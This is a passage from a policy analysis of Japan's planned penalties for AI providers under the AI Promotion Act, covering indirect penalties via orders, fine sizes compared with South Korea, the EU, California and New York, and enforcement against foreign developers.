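Another reason, though the published accounts do not attribute it to the group, is that there is no agreed standard for how reliably a model must refuse dangerous requests. A provider might block 99 percent of them in its own tests, while an outside team using a new trick gets through half the time. A court would struggle to decide whether that provider had been careless, and experts could testify honestly on both sides.

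The Supreme Court reads Article 31 of Japan's constitution as requiring criminal provisions to be clear enough for an ordinary person to tell what they forbid. A statute that punished "insufficient safety measures" might fail that test. By contrast, a company ordered to block a particular type of request by 1 March knows what it has to do and when it becomes liable. Such orders fit the draft outline, in which the group asked for clear standards and predictability.

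### What the indirect penalty would miss

The main objection is that the first order may come too late. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid the day after the model's release, the provider will not yet have received a recommendation, let alone an order. Even if the provider had taken no precautions, it would face no penalty under the amended Act as long as it reported the attack and then did what officials asked.

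A company could also save money by waiting. Suppose proper safeguards would cost 50 million yen a month, and officials need five months to get from their first suspicion to the deadline in an order. If the company does nothing until the last day and then obeys, it saves 250 million yen and pays no fine. A higher maximum fine would not change this, because the company never becomes liable for a fine. The procedure might also restart with each new weakness, so the company could do this repeatedly.

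Other laws would fill only part of the gap. Victims could sue for damages if they could prove that the provider's negligence caused their loss. If people died, prosecutors could charge individuals with professional negligence, but Japan's criminal code does not allow them to charge the company. After a JR West train derailed near Osaka in 2005 and killed 107 people, courts acquitted four of the railway's former presidents, finding that they could not have been expected to foresee the accident. An AI developer's executives could make the same argument about a model that behaved unexpectedly.

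Direct penalties also have drawbacks. A company that could be prosecuted for a weak safeguard would have a reason to hide near misses from the state, and the working group considers getting information quickly indispensable. Proving carelessness in court could take years.

The argument for indirect penalties is therefore strong where the duty is vague, but weaker where lawmakers can state exactly what a company must do. A court can easily tell whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or wrote a safety plan. Japan could directly punish developers that skip a required test or plan, and keep the indirect penalty for disputes about quality. Neither the draft outline nor the press accounts of its successor include this combination.

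### What happened to emergency orders

日本時事新聞 reported two tougher ideas from the October meeting, direct punishment and emergency orders. The group explicitly rejected direct punishment. It left out emergency orders without giving a reason, and press accounts of the later outline don't mention them either.

The group's reasons for rejecting direct punishment do not apply to emergency orders. Officials would skip only the recommendation, and the company would still receive a specific instruction and face a penalty only for defying it. Japan's personal information law already allows such orders. The Personal Information Protection Commission, an independent regulator, normally makes a recommendation before it issues an order, but it can issue an order at once when someone is seriously infringing people's rights and the matter is urgent.

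The bill could still allow officials to issue an order without first making a recommendation. In the first draft, officials proposed a power to issue orders "where necessary" and did not state that a recommendation must always come first. Kyodo's later account puts the recommendation first, but it may describe only the normal case. If the final text contains no exception, officials facing a cyberattack on hospitals could issue an order only after the provider had failed to follow a recommendation.

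### What the company could do about an order

No published account names the authority that would issue recommendations and orders. The Cabinet Office, which the prime minister formally heads, is the obvious candidate, but the government could give the power to another minister or an independent commission. AISI would be an unusual choice, although Faisal reports that it would help judge whether safeguards are adequate.

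The general rules are clearer, because Japan's Administrative Procedure Act applies to most orders of this kind unless another statute makes an exception. Under that Act, a recommendation is administrative guidance, which a company may decline to follow, and officials may not treat the company badly merely for declining. They can still issue an order if the AI Promotion Act gives them that power. A company that thinks a recommendation has no legal basis can ask the authority to withdraw it, but usually can't challenge the recommendation in court.

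Before issuing an order, the authority must tell the company what it plans to require, and the facts and legal basis for it, and give the company a reasonable time to respond. A formal hearing, in which the company can appear in person and question officials, is mainly for when the state wants to revoke a licence. AI providers have no licence, so they would probably get only the simpler procedure, a chance to defend themselves in writing. The authority can skip this procedure in an emergency, but it must give reasons for the order either way.

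A company that disagrees with the order can challenge it in two ways. It can ask for an administrative review within three months of learning of the order. If a minister issued the order, the request usually goes to the same minister, but an official who took no part in the original decision examines it, and an outside board normally gives an opinion. The company can also sue the state to have the order cancelled, generally within six months. It may do both, and does not normally have to request a review before suing.

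Neither step suspends the order. The company has to obey it in the meantime unless a court agrees to suspend it, which the court can do only if there is an urgent need to avoid serious damage. For an AI provider, the request for a suspension may be the most important stage of the case, because if the order is to switch off a popular feature, winning two years later would be worth little. The judge would have to weigh the company's losses against a danger that only a few specialists can assess.

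A company that ignores an order it considers illegal takes a large risk, but if prosecutors charge it, it can argue that the order was illegal. In a well-known case from Yamagata prefecture, local officials hurriedly approved a children's playground so that a bathhouse offering sexual services could not legally open nearby. Prosecutors charged the bathhouse company with operating in a prohibited area. In 1978 the Supreme Court acquitted the company because officials had misused their power in approving the playground.

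### How a case would reach a court

What happens after a company defies an order depends on the type of penalty, which the draft outline left blank. Faisal reports that individuals could face prison terms. If that is right, the penalty would be criminal.

The authority would file a complaint with the police or prosecutors, who would investigate, because it could not impose a criminal fine itself. Only prosecutors can bring charges, and they may drop a case despite having enough evidence, for example because the company has since obeyed the order. For fines of up to one million yen, they can use a summary procedure without a trial if the accused agrees. A higher fine requires an ordinary trial, in which prosecutors must prove that the company received the order and failed to carry it out.

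An administrative fine would be simpler. The authority would notify a district court, which would decide on the fine in a non-criminal proceeding, often on paper. The company would get no criminal record. Regulators usually impose surcharges directly, but none of the accounts of the proposal mentions one.

If the penalty is criminal, the bill will also need a clause that makes the company itself punishable, because Japanese criminal law punishes only human beings unless a statute provides otherwise. Many regulatory statutes therefore contain a dual liability provision, under which a court can punish an employee or executive who commits an offence in the course of business and also fine the company. The company can avoid the fine only by showing that it took proper care in choosing and supervising that person.

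If the head of a Japanese subsidiary received an order to stop a model from giving instructions for cyberattacks and decided to do nothing, the court could convict the executive for that decision and fine the company for failing to prevent it. An engineer who wanted to carry out the order but lacked permission would be a poor candidate for prosecution. The case would be harder if someone at headquarters abroad made the decision, because the person who defied the order might then be in a different country from the person who received it.

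### How often similar orders have led to punishment

The closest Japanese comparison is the personal information law, which uses report collection, inspections, recommendations and orders. The maximum penalties Faisal gives for the AI bill match the ones that law has set for defying an order. On 10 July 2026, the Diet amended the law to make personal data easier to use for AI development and to strengthen safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The law's record so far predates that amendment.

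Most cases under the law end well before an order. In June 2023, for instance, the Personal Information Protection Commission cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data without consent. It warned that it might take further action, but the caution itself carried no penalty.

The commission made its first formal recommendation in August 2019, to the recruitment company Recruit Career. The company had used students' browsing data to predict how likely they were to turn down a job offer, and sold the scores to employers. It had not obtained proper consent from nearly 8,000 of the students. Recruit Career had already closed the service by the time of the recommendation, and the commission could not fine it for what it had done. Critics of indirect penalties would expect this result.

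Orders have been rare. In July 2020 the commission issued orders against two websites that published the names and addresses of people who had gone bankrupt. In January 2023 it filed a criminal complaint against the operator of a similar site who had ignored an order, apparently its first complaint of that kind. It is unclear whether prosecutors brought charges.

These are too few cases to calculate a rate of punishment, but they suggest that a conviction for defying an order would be rare. Supporters of the AI bill could argue that the penalty works without being used, because established companies give in early. Recruit Career had a brand to protect and depended on employers and students in Japan, while the people who held out ran obscure websites and had little to lose. A large foreign AI developer also has a brand to protect, but it may depend much less on Japan.

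### One company that obeys late and one that never answers

Suppose outside testers show that two covered chatbots can help people break into hospital networks. The government takes the same steps with both providers. One cooperates with the inquiry but delays fixing its chatbot, while the other ignores every letter from the government. The time limits below are invented because the government has not proposed any.

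| Day | Government | Company that obeys late | Company that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns of the weakness | Knows of it too | Knows of it too |
| 10 | Demands test results and records within 14 days | Starts collecting them | No reply |
| 24 | Deadline for the answer | Answers fully and truthfully | Breaches the reporting duty |
| 60 | Recommends stronger safeguards within 30 days | Promises to consider them | No reply |
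| 90 | Deadline in the recommendation | Has changed nothing | Has changed nothing |
| 95 | Announces a planned order and invites a written defence within 14 days | Asks for more time | No reply |
| 115 | Issues the order, with 30 days to comply | Starts the repairs | No reply |
| 145 | Deadline in the order | Finishes the repairs | Breaches the order |
| 160 | Decides whether to file a criminal complaint | Has no reason to fear one | Faces one |

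The first company pays nothing, although hospitals were exposed for almost five months. If criminals had used its chatbot to shut down a hospital on day 100, the company would have had to report the attack but would have owed no penalty for the weak safeguards. If Faisal's account is correct, the government might have named the company publicly after day 90. If officials had been able to issue emergency orders, they could have required the repairs in the first weeks.

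The second company is already liable on day 24, four months before it breaches the order. Officials could file a complaint then, but they might prefer to wait because the penalty for silence could be small. Under the privacy law, failing to answer the commission or lying to it brings only a modest fine, while defying an order can bring a prison term. If the AI bill follows the same pattern, a company with something to hide might accept the fine rather than give the government evidence for an order.

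Officials could still issue an order if the company stayed silent, because they could rely on the outside testers' findings. After day 160, prosecutors would need months to investigate, and a contested trial could last another year or more. Hospitals would remain exposed throughout, because neither a complaint nor a fine would fix the chatbot.

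## How large should the fines be?

The government has not published an amount. The draft outline of 18 November 2026 gave neither the type of penalty nor its maximum, as 日本時事新聞 noted. Two reports on the 27 November outline, Jiji's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* and IT之家's summary of Kyodo's, contain no figure. Only Faisal gives a figure. In that account, a company that disobeyed an order would risk a fine of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals up to a year in prison.

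Faisal names no source for these amounts and cites the Japan Times only on a different point, so they are unconfirmed. They are plausible, because the personal information law and the Information Distribution Platform Act, which applies to large platforms such as Google and X, set the same maximums for defying an order. Japan's Justice Ministry checks new criminal penalties against existing ones, so drafters tend to copy them. That also means anyone who knows Japanese regulatory law could have guessed 100 million yen without seeing the bill.

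If the drafters also copy the personal information law's lesser penalties, the fine for failing to report to the regulator will be tiny. That law has set a maximum of 500,000 yen (about $3,100) for failing to report or lying to the regulator, which is one two-hundredth of the fine for defying an order.

None of these reports quotes a company, party or business group on the amount. Support for penalties in general goes back to at least April, when the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to consider adding them to the AI Promotion Act, according to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy*. The party was worried about deepfakes and copyright infringement, which the new duties apparently would not cover.

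### South Korea's much smaller fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the Japanese law, it is largely meant to promote AI, but it also imposes binding duties and administrative fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $21,000 at about 1,450 won to the dollar). Japan's reported maximum is about thirty times as high.

A company can face the Korean fine on three grounds. The first is failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, the law's term for systems used in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. The second, which applies only to large foreign providers, is failing to appoint a representative in Korea. The third is disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

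Only the third resembles the Japanese plan. Korea requires developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce those models' risks, but a developer that fails to do so first receives an order and is fined only if it disobeys. Korea thus already has an indirect penalty for unsafe frontier models, though the maximum fine is far lower than Japan's would be and it carries no criminal record.

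No one knows yet whether such a small fine works. The science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

Korean lawmakers are already trying to change the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would have the state designate and manage AI models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. Kim's office argued that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no proper system for dangerous models. Japan's working group found much the same gap in Japan's law. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance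 and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

Other bills would relax the requirements. One would remove the labelling requirement where AI is used only for simple edits, such as correcting colours or generating a background. 안 mentions no proposal to change the maximum fine. Unless Kim Sung-won's bill contains penalties of its own, Korea could end up with stricter duties for dangerous models but a fine too small to have much effect on their developers.

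### Heavier fines in Europe and two American states

The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above 500 million euros.

The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026, and it does not have to issue an order first. It can fine a provider that breaches its duties intentionally or through negligence, supplies misleading information, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

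California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general has to sue to obtain it. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own safety framework.

New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

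| Law | Maximum | Approximate dollars | Type | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (reported by Faisal, unconfirmed) | 100 million yen; a year in prison for individuals | 628,000 | Apparently criminal | Disobeying an order |
| South Korea | 30 million won | 21,000 | Administrative fine | Not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, or disobeying an order |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 17 million or more | Administrative fine | Intentional or negligent breach, misleading information, or refusing access to a model |
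| California | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million | Civil penalty | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, or breaking its own framework |
| New York (from 2027) | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 1 million to 3 million | Civil penalty | Missing reports or false statements |

The working group had the European and Californian maximums in front of it on 11 November, in a comparison table that 日本時事新聞 describes.

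Japan would be the only one of the five to threaten executives with prison for defying a safety order. A company can't serve a prison sentence for an employee, so the threat may worry a manager in Tokyo more than the fine does. But Japanese courts usually suspend short sentences for first offenders, so the most likely result would be a criminal record without time in prison.

### What the maximums mean to a large developer

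OpenAI's revenue in 2025, its last full year, was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The next table compares each maximum fine with that figure. OpenAI's revenue has grown since, so the fixed amounts are now an even smaller share of it.

| Maximum fine | Share of $13 billion | Time OpenAI took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, $21,000 | 0.0002% | Under a minute |
| Japan, $628,000 | 0.005% | 25 minutes |
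| California, $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| New York, later violations, $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| European Union, $390 million | 3% | 11 days |

The European maximum for OpenAI is about 620 times the Japanese one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, which averages more than 100 million yen a minute.

Revenue is an imperfect measure because OpenAI spent more than it earned that year. But it has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, so it could easily pay $628,000.

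The comparison also overstates how severe the European law is, since regulators rarely impose the maximum. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but the largest fine made public by 2025, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, was 1.2 billion euros, or around 1 percent of Meta's turnover. If the Commission fined OpenAI the same share of its turnover, the fine would be about $130 million, still more than 200 times the Japanese maximum.

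### When it pays to obey

A company that cared only about money would obey an order if obeying cost less than defying it:

C < p × F + L

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that a company is punished for defying the order, and F is the fine. L is the reputation and business the company expects to lose by defying the order.

Suppose the safeguards required by an order cost 50 million yen a month, or 600 million yen a year, and the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being fined the full 100 million yen. The expected fine is then 20 million yen, enough to pay for about twelve days of safeguards. The company would save money by defying the order for a year unless it expected to lose more than 580 million yen in other ways. Even if the fine were certain, it would equal only two months of safeguards.

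With a one in five chance of punishment, the fine alone would outweigh the cost of 600 million yen only if it exceeded 3 billion yen, thirty times the reported maximum. A fine of 3 percent of OpenAI's worldwide revenue, about 62 billion yen, would outweigh the cost even with a 1 percent chance of punishment.

These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. Safeguards for a popular model need engineers and computing power, and a large developer could easily spend more than 50 million yen a month on them. If an order required the developer to withdraw a profitable feature, C would also include the lost sales.

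An indirect penalty punishes a company for defying an order, so officials already know which company it is and what it was supposed to do. To punish unsafe conduct directly, the state first has to discover the conduct and prove that it was careless. The probability of punishment, p, should therefore be higher with an indirect penalty. But complaints to prosecutors have been rare under Japan's personal information law, which gives companies less reason to worry.

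The other losses from a conviction matter most. Japanese ministries and local governments often suspend convicted companies from bidding for contracts, and private customers may leave too. If a provider sold 50 billion yen of services a year in Japan, losing a little over 1 percent of those sales would make up the missing 580 million yen. A small fine could therefore be enough for a company with that much business in the country, because a conviction would also cost it sales.

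A provider with few paying customers in Japan has much less to lose. It might offer a free chatbot to two million people there and earn its money in other countries. Its L would be close to zero, so a fine of 100 million yen would be nearly all it would lose by not complying. The fine would need to be highest for this kind of company.

The formula also treats the fine as the price of breaking the law, and many companies don't think of the law that way. Under Japanese company law, directors who knowingly have their company break the law can be liable for the resulting losses. A lawyer might tell a client that answering the Cabinet Office is optional, but could not say that about an order backed by a criminal penalty of any size. For these companies, even a small fine would make a large difference, and increasing it would add little. The amount matters for a company that would weigh the fine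 against the gain from disobeying, and officials have not shown how many such companies exist.

### Could Japan fine the same company again?

The published accounts do not cover whether a company could be fined more than once for continuing to ignore the same order. Under the ordinary rules of Japanese criminal law, ignoring one order would probably be one offence, even if it went on for a year. Ignoring a second order would be a second offence, and a court sentencing a company for both at once could add the two maximum fines together. The limit for three ignored orders would therefore be 300 million yen.

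That is a slow way to put pressure on a company. In the example above, officials would need six orders and six convictions, each taking months, before the fines matched one year's cost of safeguards.

A charge for every day of delay would work better. The safeguards in the example cost about 1.6 million yen a day, so a daily charge of 2 million yen would make waiting more expensive than complying. The total would grow until the company complied, so officials would not have to guess how long it might delay. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the European Commission charge up to 5 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

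Japan has almost abandoned the use of repeated fines against people who fail to carry out a duty. Law textbooks cite one surviving example, an erosion control law of 1897, which lets officials impose fines of up to 500 yen. The Diet could create a modern version, but the government would have to design it nearly from scratch.

### Reasons to keep the maximum low

The easiest argument for a maximum fine of 100 million yen is consistency. If a company can be fined at most that much for defying an order about the personal data of a million people, the government would have to explain why defying an order about a chatbot should carry a larger fine.

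The government could easily justify a larger fine. A weak safeguard that lets criminals shut down hospitals could kill people, which few privacy violations do. Japanese law also already allows larger criminal fines for companies, up to 700 million yen for serious securities offences and 1 billion yen for some thefts of trade secrets meant for use abroad. The government could set the AI fine at ten times the reported amount and still stay within existing practice.

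The effect on small developers is another reason for caution. A fine of 100 million yen would take a fifth of a start-up's yearly sales of 500 million yen, and might close it. However, a judge could impose much less than the maximum, and few companies of that size would meet the criteria for high-performance AI. This argument is an objection to a fixed sum, since a fine that is trivial for Google would be heavy for a start-up.

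The government also wants AI companies to invest in Japan and worries that penalties could deter them. This worry has some basis, since strict or unclear rules can keep products out of a market. In 2024 Apple delayed AI features in the European Union and Meta withheld a new model there. Both blamed European rules and uncertainty about how officials would apply them, but neither singled out the size of the fines.

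Under an indirect penalty, a company that intends to obey orders expects to pay nothing. The maximum fine should affect its plans only if it fears an order it cannot carry out, such as one to make a model impossible to misuse. Clear orders and a quick way to challenge them would reassure such a company more than a low maximum, which would mainly benefit companies that expected to disobey.

### Fines that grow with sales

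Japan can already make large companies pay more through surcharges. A regulator calculates a surcharge by formula, usually from the company's sales, and imposes it without prosecutors or a criminal trial. The company can then challenge it in court.

The oldest and best-known surcharge is in competition law, where a company that joins a cartel normally pays 10 percent of up to ten years' sales of the affected product. In 2023 the Japan Fair Trade Commission ordered Chugoku Electric Power to pay about 70.7 billion yen over an electricity cartel, roughly 700 times the reported maximum for AI. The rate for misleading advertising is 3 percent. The smartphone software law, which applies to Apple and Google, sets a rate of 20 percent, rising to 30 percent for repeat offenders. These laws generally count sales of the product concerned in Japan, whereas the European AI fine is based on the company's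 worldwide sales of all products.

The most recent precedent is in the personal information law, which also seems to be the source of the 100 million yen figure. In April 2026 the government submitted a bill to fine businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). Under the old rules, a company paid the state nothing for past violations if it stopped when the regulator told it to. The Diet passed the bill on 10 July.

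Under Japan's amended Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company that illegally obtains or uses personal data must pay an amount equal to its unlawful profit, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News. The penalty applies only to serious cases that affect more than 1,000 people, a limit that reflects businesses' fear that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data. Opposition parties called the penalties insufficient. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the amendments also affect companies outside Japan that handle the data of people in Japan while offering them goods or services. In principle, the changes take effect within two years of their promulgation on 17 July 2026.

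Supporters of a low maximum fine for AI can cite the privacy law's criminal fine, while supporters of a surcharge can respond that the government itself no longer considered that fine sufficient.

The vote on the privacy bill may also indicate how the Diet would divide over AI penalties. The ruling coalition, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai supported the bill, while the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists opposed it. The bill covered much more than penalties, as it also let companies use sensitive data, including medical histories, for AI development without consent. But on the penalties themselves, businesses wanted weaker ones and the opposition wanted stronger ones, and both could easily take the same positions again.

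A surcharge equal to profit would work poorly for AI safety. A provider that neglects its safeguards may earn nothing extra and only save the cost of the work. A surcharge equal to those savings would leave the provider no worse off than if it had obeyed, and it would keep the savings whenever it escaped punishment. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the surcharge would have to be more than five times the savings to make obeying cheaper.

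Sales are easier to measure, but they don't reliably reflect how dangerous an AI system is. A free chatbot may have no sales in Japan, and an unreleased model that breaks into a Japanese company's servers has none. A surcharge based on a percentage of sales would be zero in both cases, so the law would also need a minimum amount.

One possible rule would be a fine of 100 million yen or 3 percent of sales in Japan, whichever is higher. The percentage would be the higher amount for companies with sales in Japan above about 3.3 billion yen. The table compares this rule with a fixed fine and the European formula for three invented companies. The third company has the same worldwide revenue as OpenAI had in 2025.

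| Company | Fixed fine | 100 million yen or 3% of Japanese sales | European formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese start-up, sales of 500 million yen | 100 million yen | 100 million yen | 2.8 billion yen |
| Japanese developer, sales of 5 billion yen | 100 million yen | 150 million yen | 2.8 billion yen |
| American developer, sales of 50 billion yen in Japan and $13 billion worldwide | 100 million yen | 1.5 billion yen | 62 billion yen |

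Under the European formula, the start-up could be fined more than five times its yearly sales, which would ruin it. For many other breaches, the EU's AI Act limits small companies' fines to the lower of the two figures, but the article on general-purpose models, as the EU adopted it in 2024, has no such exception. Japan could protect small developers by applying only the percentage, without the minimum, or by setting a lower rate for them, as its competition law does.

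A penalty of 3 percent of the American developer's Japanese sales would be fifteen times the reported maximum, but still not enough by itself to deter the developer. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the expected payment would be 300 million yen, half the yearly cost of the safeguards in the earlier example. At the smartphone law's 20 percent rate, the surcharge would be 10 billion yen and the expected payment 2 billion, more than three times the yearly cost of the safeguards.

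A surcharge would take longer to prepare than a fine. Officials would have to decide which sales to count when a company sells its model through cloud providers, and who would calculate the amount. The Cabinet Office's AI team lacks the hundreds of experienced staff that the Fair Trade Commission has for such work. In 2023 the privacy regulator began the review that led to its surcharge, which the Diet passed almost three years later. A government that wants to finish its AI bill early may therefore prefer to copy an existing fine.

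## Can Japan enforce the law against American companies it depends on?

A fine deters a company only if Japan can collect it, and the companies the bill mainly concerns run their models from the United States. Japan needs a law that applies to them, a way to deliver an order to them, and a way to make them pay if they ignore it. The working group's draft outline of 18 November 2026 covers only whether the law should apply to them.

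### Extending the law to foreign companies

Under the draft outline, the law would cover foreign AI services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains that South Korea's AI Basic Act already applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, even if the company has no office or server in the country. Japan's personal information law also covers foreign companies, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026).

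The drafters also have to decide which company in a corporate group has the duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Japanese subsidiaries, but the people who decide how to train and protect the models mostly work for the American parents. An order sent to a subsidiary might reach only staff who sell the product and can't change it. If the duty falls on whoever provides the service, officials will usually have to send the order to the parent.

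### Delivering an order

Under international law, officials generally can't use compulsory powers in another country without its consent. The Cabinet Office could not inspect an office in San Francisco, and the US government might object if the Cabinet Office mailed a binding order there. Japanese consulates can deliver documents, but the company may refuse to accept them.

In 2008, the Japan Fair Trade Commission was examining a bid by the mining company BHP Billiton for its rival Rio Tinto. BHP refused to accept a demand for information that the commission had sent through a consulate. The commission then posted a notice at its own office, which Japanese law treats as delivery abroad after six weeks. BHP dropped the bid that November for other reasons, so it is unclear whether the demand would have worked. A six-week delay would be too long during a cyberattack on hospitals, even if it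 may be tolerable in a merger case.

The usual solution is to make foreign companies appoint a representative in the country. South Korea requires this of an AI company that has no address or office there and meets any one of four criteria, according to 이:

- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year
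- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act

The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced models and checks that documents about "high-impact" systems are accurate and up to date. They don't have to be Korean, but they must be able to deal with officials in Korean. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the state treats the breach as the company's own. A company that appoints nobody faces a fine of 20 million won (about $14,000), which does not rise for repeated failures.

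None of the five items in the draft outline requires companies to appoint a representative, and no press account of the 27 November outline mentions such a requirement. The government could still add one. Without it, officials would have to hope that a company's Japanese subsidiary agreed to accept orders for its parent.

Until April 2022, Japan's privacy regulator could advise foreign companies and make recommendations to them, but it could not give them orders or demand reports backed by penalties. The Diet had to add those powers later, along with rules for delivering documents abroad. The AI bill could include the same rules from the start.

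### Collecting a fine

A Japanese court can fine an American company, but it can collect the money only from what the company owns in Japan. American courts do not enforce other countries' criminal fines, a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825. Assets in Japan could include bank accounts, shares in a subsidiary and money owed by Japanese customers. The subsidiary's own money is generally out of reach because the subsidiary is legally a separate company.

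If a developer sells to large Japanese companies, the money they owe it for a few weeks of service might cover the 100 million yen maximum penalty that Faisal reports, if a court seized it. A developer that only offers a free chatbot might own nothing in Japan that a court could seize.

A criminal case can also fail before it reaches that stage. Under Japan's code of criminal procedure, a charge lapses if the court can't deliver it to the accused within two months. Prosecutors could ask the American authorities for help under a treaty in force since 2006, but such requests are often slow. An administrative fine would avoid the two-month limit, but Japan would still have to find assets to collect it from.

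The reported maximum prison term of one year would be a weak threat to an executive in California. Japan's extradition treaty with the United States covers only offences punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries, so only people who lived in or visited Japan would risk prison.

The table shows what each tool could do and whether it is part of the proposal.

| Tool | Use against a foreign company | Status |
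|---|---|---|
| Use in Japan as the legal link | Makes the law apply | In the draft outline |
| Required representative in Japan | Gives officials someone to deliver orders to | Not in the draft outline or press accounts |
| Subsidiary and assets in Japan | Provide a contact and something to seize | Depends on the company; no reported duty to have either |
| Public naming | Puts customers and investors on notice | Reported only by Faisal |
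| Limits on government purchasing | Cost the company public contracts | Not in the draft outline or press accounts |

As a last resort, the state could make internet providers block a service. Japan would find this hard because its constitution protects the secrecy of communications and its telecommunications law strictly regulates it, as Chambers notes. In 2018 the government encouraged providers to block three manga piracy sites. NTT agreed, a lawyer sued, and the government's expert panel could not agree on a blocking law. Blocking a chatbot that people use at work would be harder to defend than blocking piracy sites.

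### How earlier laws worked on foreign technology companies

Japan extended its Telecommunications Business Act to foreign providers in a 2020 amendment that took effect in April 2021. Until then, the communications ministry had in practice not applied the law to companies without equipment in Japan. Foreign providers must now register with the ministry or notify it, appoint a local representative and file reports. The ministry can publicly name those that break the law. Dozens of companies complied. An AI chatbot may fall outside this law because it doesn't carry messages between people, so the AI bill would need its own rule on representatives.

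Japanese company law had long required foreign firms that continuously do business in Japan to register there and name a representative, but many technology companies had ignored this and the state had done little about it. In March 2022 the justice and communications ministries used the list of companies that had come forward to ask 48 companies to register. In June the Justice Ministry reported seven holdouts to the Tokyo District Court, which could fine them up to 1 million yen each. Google, Meta and Twitter all registered that summer. People defamed online could then sue them in Japan without sending papers overseas.

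Such a small fine can't have worried Google. Registering was easy, and refusing would have meant openly breaking the law in a country where the company earned a great deal. A Japanese AI law could therefore get companies to do simple things, such as naming a contact or filing a report, even with weak penalties. But the registration drive is poor evidence that they would obey an order to withdraw a profitable feature.

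The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, is more demanding. It requires large platforms to publish their rules for removing posts and normally to answer removal requests within a week. The communications ministry designated Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Japan's LY Corporation that same month. Fifteen months later, it acted against Google, X and three others for breaching the duty to publish. The companies had stayed in Japan without fully complying. If enforcement of the AI bill is as slow, officials could spend more than a year getting basic paperwork from a company that wants to stay in Japan.

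The smartphone competition law has had the clearest results. The Diet passed it in June 2024, the Fair Trade Commission designated Apple and Google in March 2025, and the main duties took effect that December. Apple warned that the law would expose users to malware and fraud, but it opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores on time. Apple sells many iPhones in Japan, so the law's 20 percent surcharge would be expensive. The AI bill's reported penalty would be tiny by comparison, and some developers would have much less Japanese revenue to protect.

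Japan has also changed the behavior of American companies without fining them. In 2021 Apple settled a Fair Trade Commission investigation by letting apps for music, books and video link to their own websites, and it made the change worldwide. In April 2025 the commission ordered Google to stop making phone manufacturers favor its search engine and browser. This was the commission's first such order against an American technology giant.

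The Fair Trade Commission had years to investigate these cases, and it knew the businesses well. None of the cases tested whether a foreign company would obey an order within days in an emergency. But the companies argued, delayed and then mostly did what the law required, which makes it less likely that large American developers would simply ignore a Japanese order.

### How much Japan relies on American AI

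Japanese people and companies use generative AI much more than they did when the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. According to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, 26.7 percent of individuals had used it, almost three times the share a year earlier, and 55.2 percent of companies used it at work. The surveys are from fiscal 2024, so current use is probably higher. The figures include use of Japanese products, but ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are among the most widely used services.

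Use of generative AI varies greatly between industries. Adoption was only 8.9 percent in health care, nursing and welfare, and 12.4 percent in logistics and transport, according to figures the government gave its expert panel in October 2026, reported by 日本時事新聞. If an American chatbot became unavailable, most hospitals and delivery companies would continue much as before. Software companies, banks and consultancies would have a harder time because many have built AI into their daily work.

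Business ties are also close. In February 2025 the technology investor SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its own companies. The two companies set up a joint venture to sell AI services to Japanese businesses. Anthropic opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in October 2025.

The government is becoming a large customer too. It planned to offer its own AI platform, Gennai, to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Digital Agency, which runs Gennai, announced a partnership in October 2025 to add OpenAI's models to the platform. It has also added a Japanese translation model from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks and invited other domestic developers to offer their models. Because Gennai can run several models, officials could replace one supplier without rebuilding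 the whole system.

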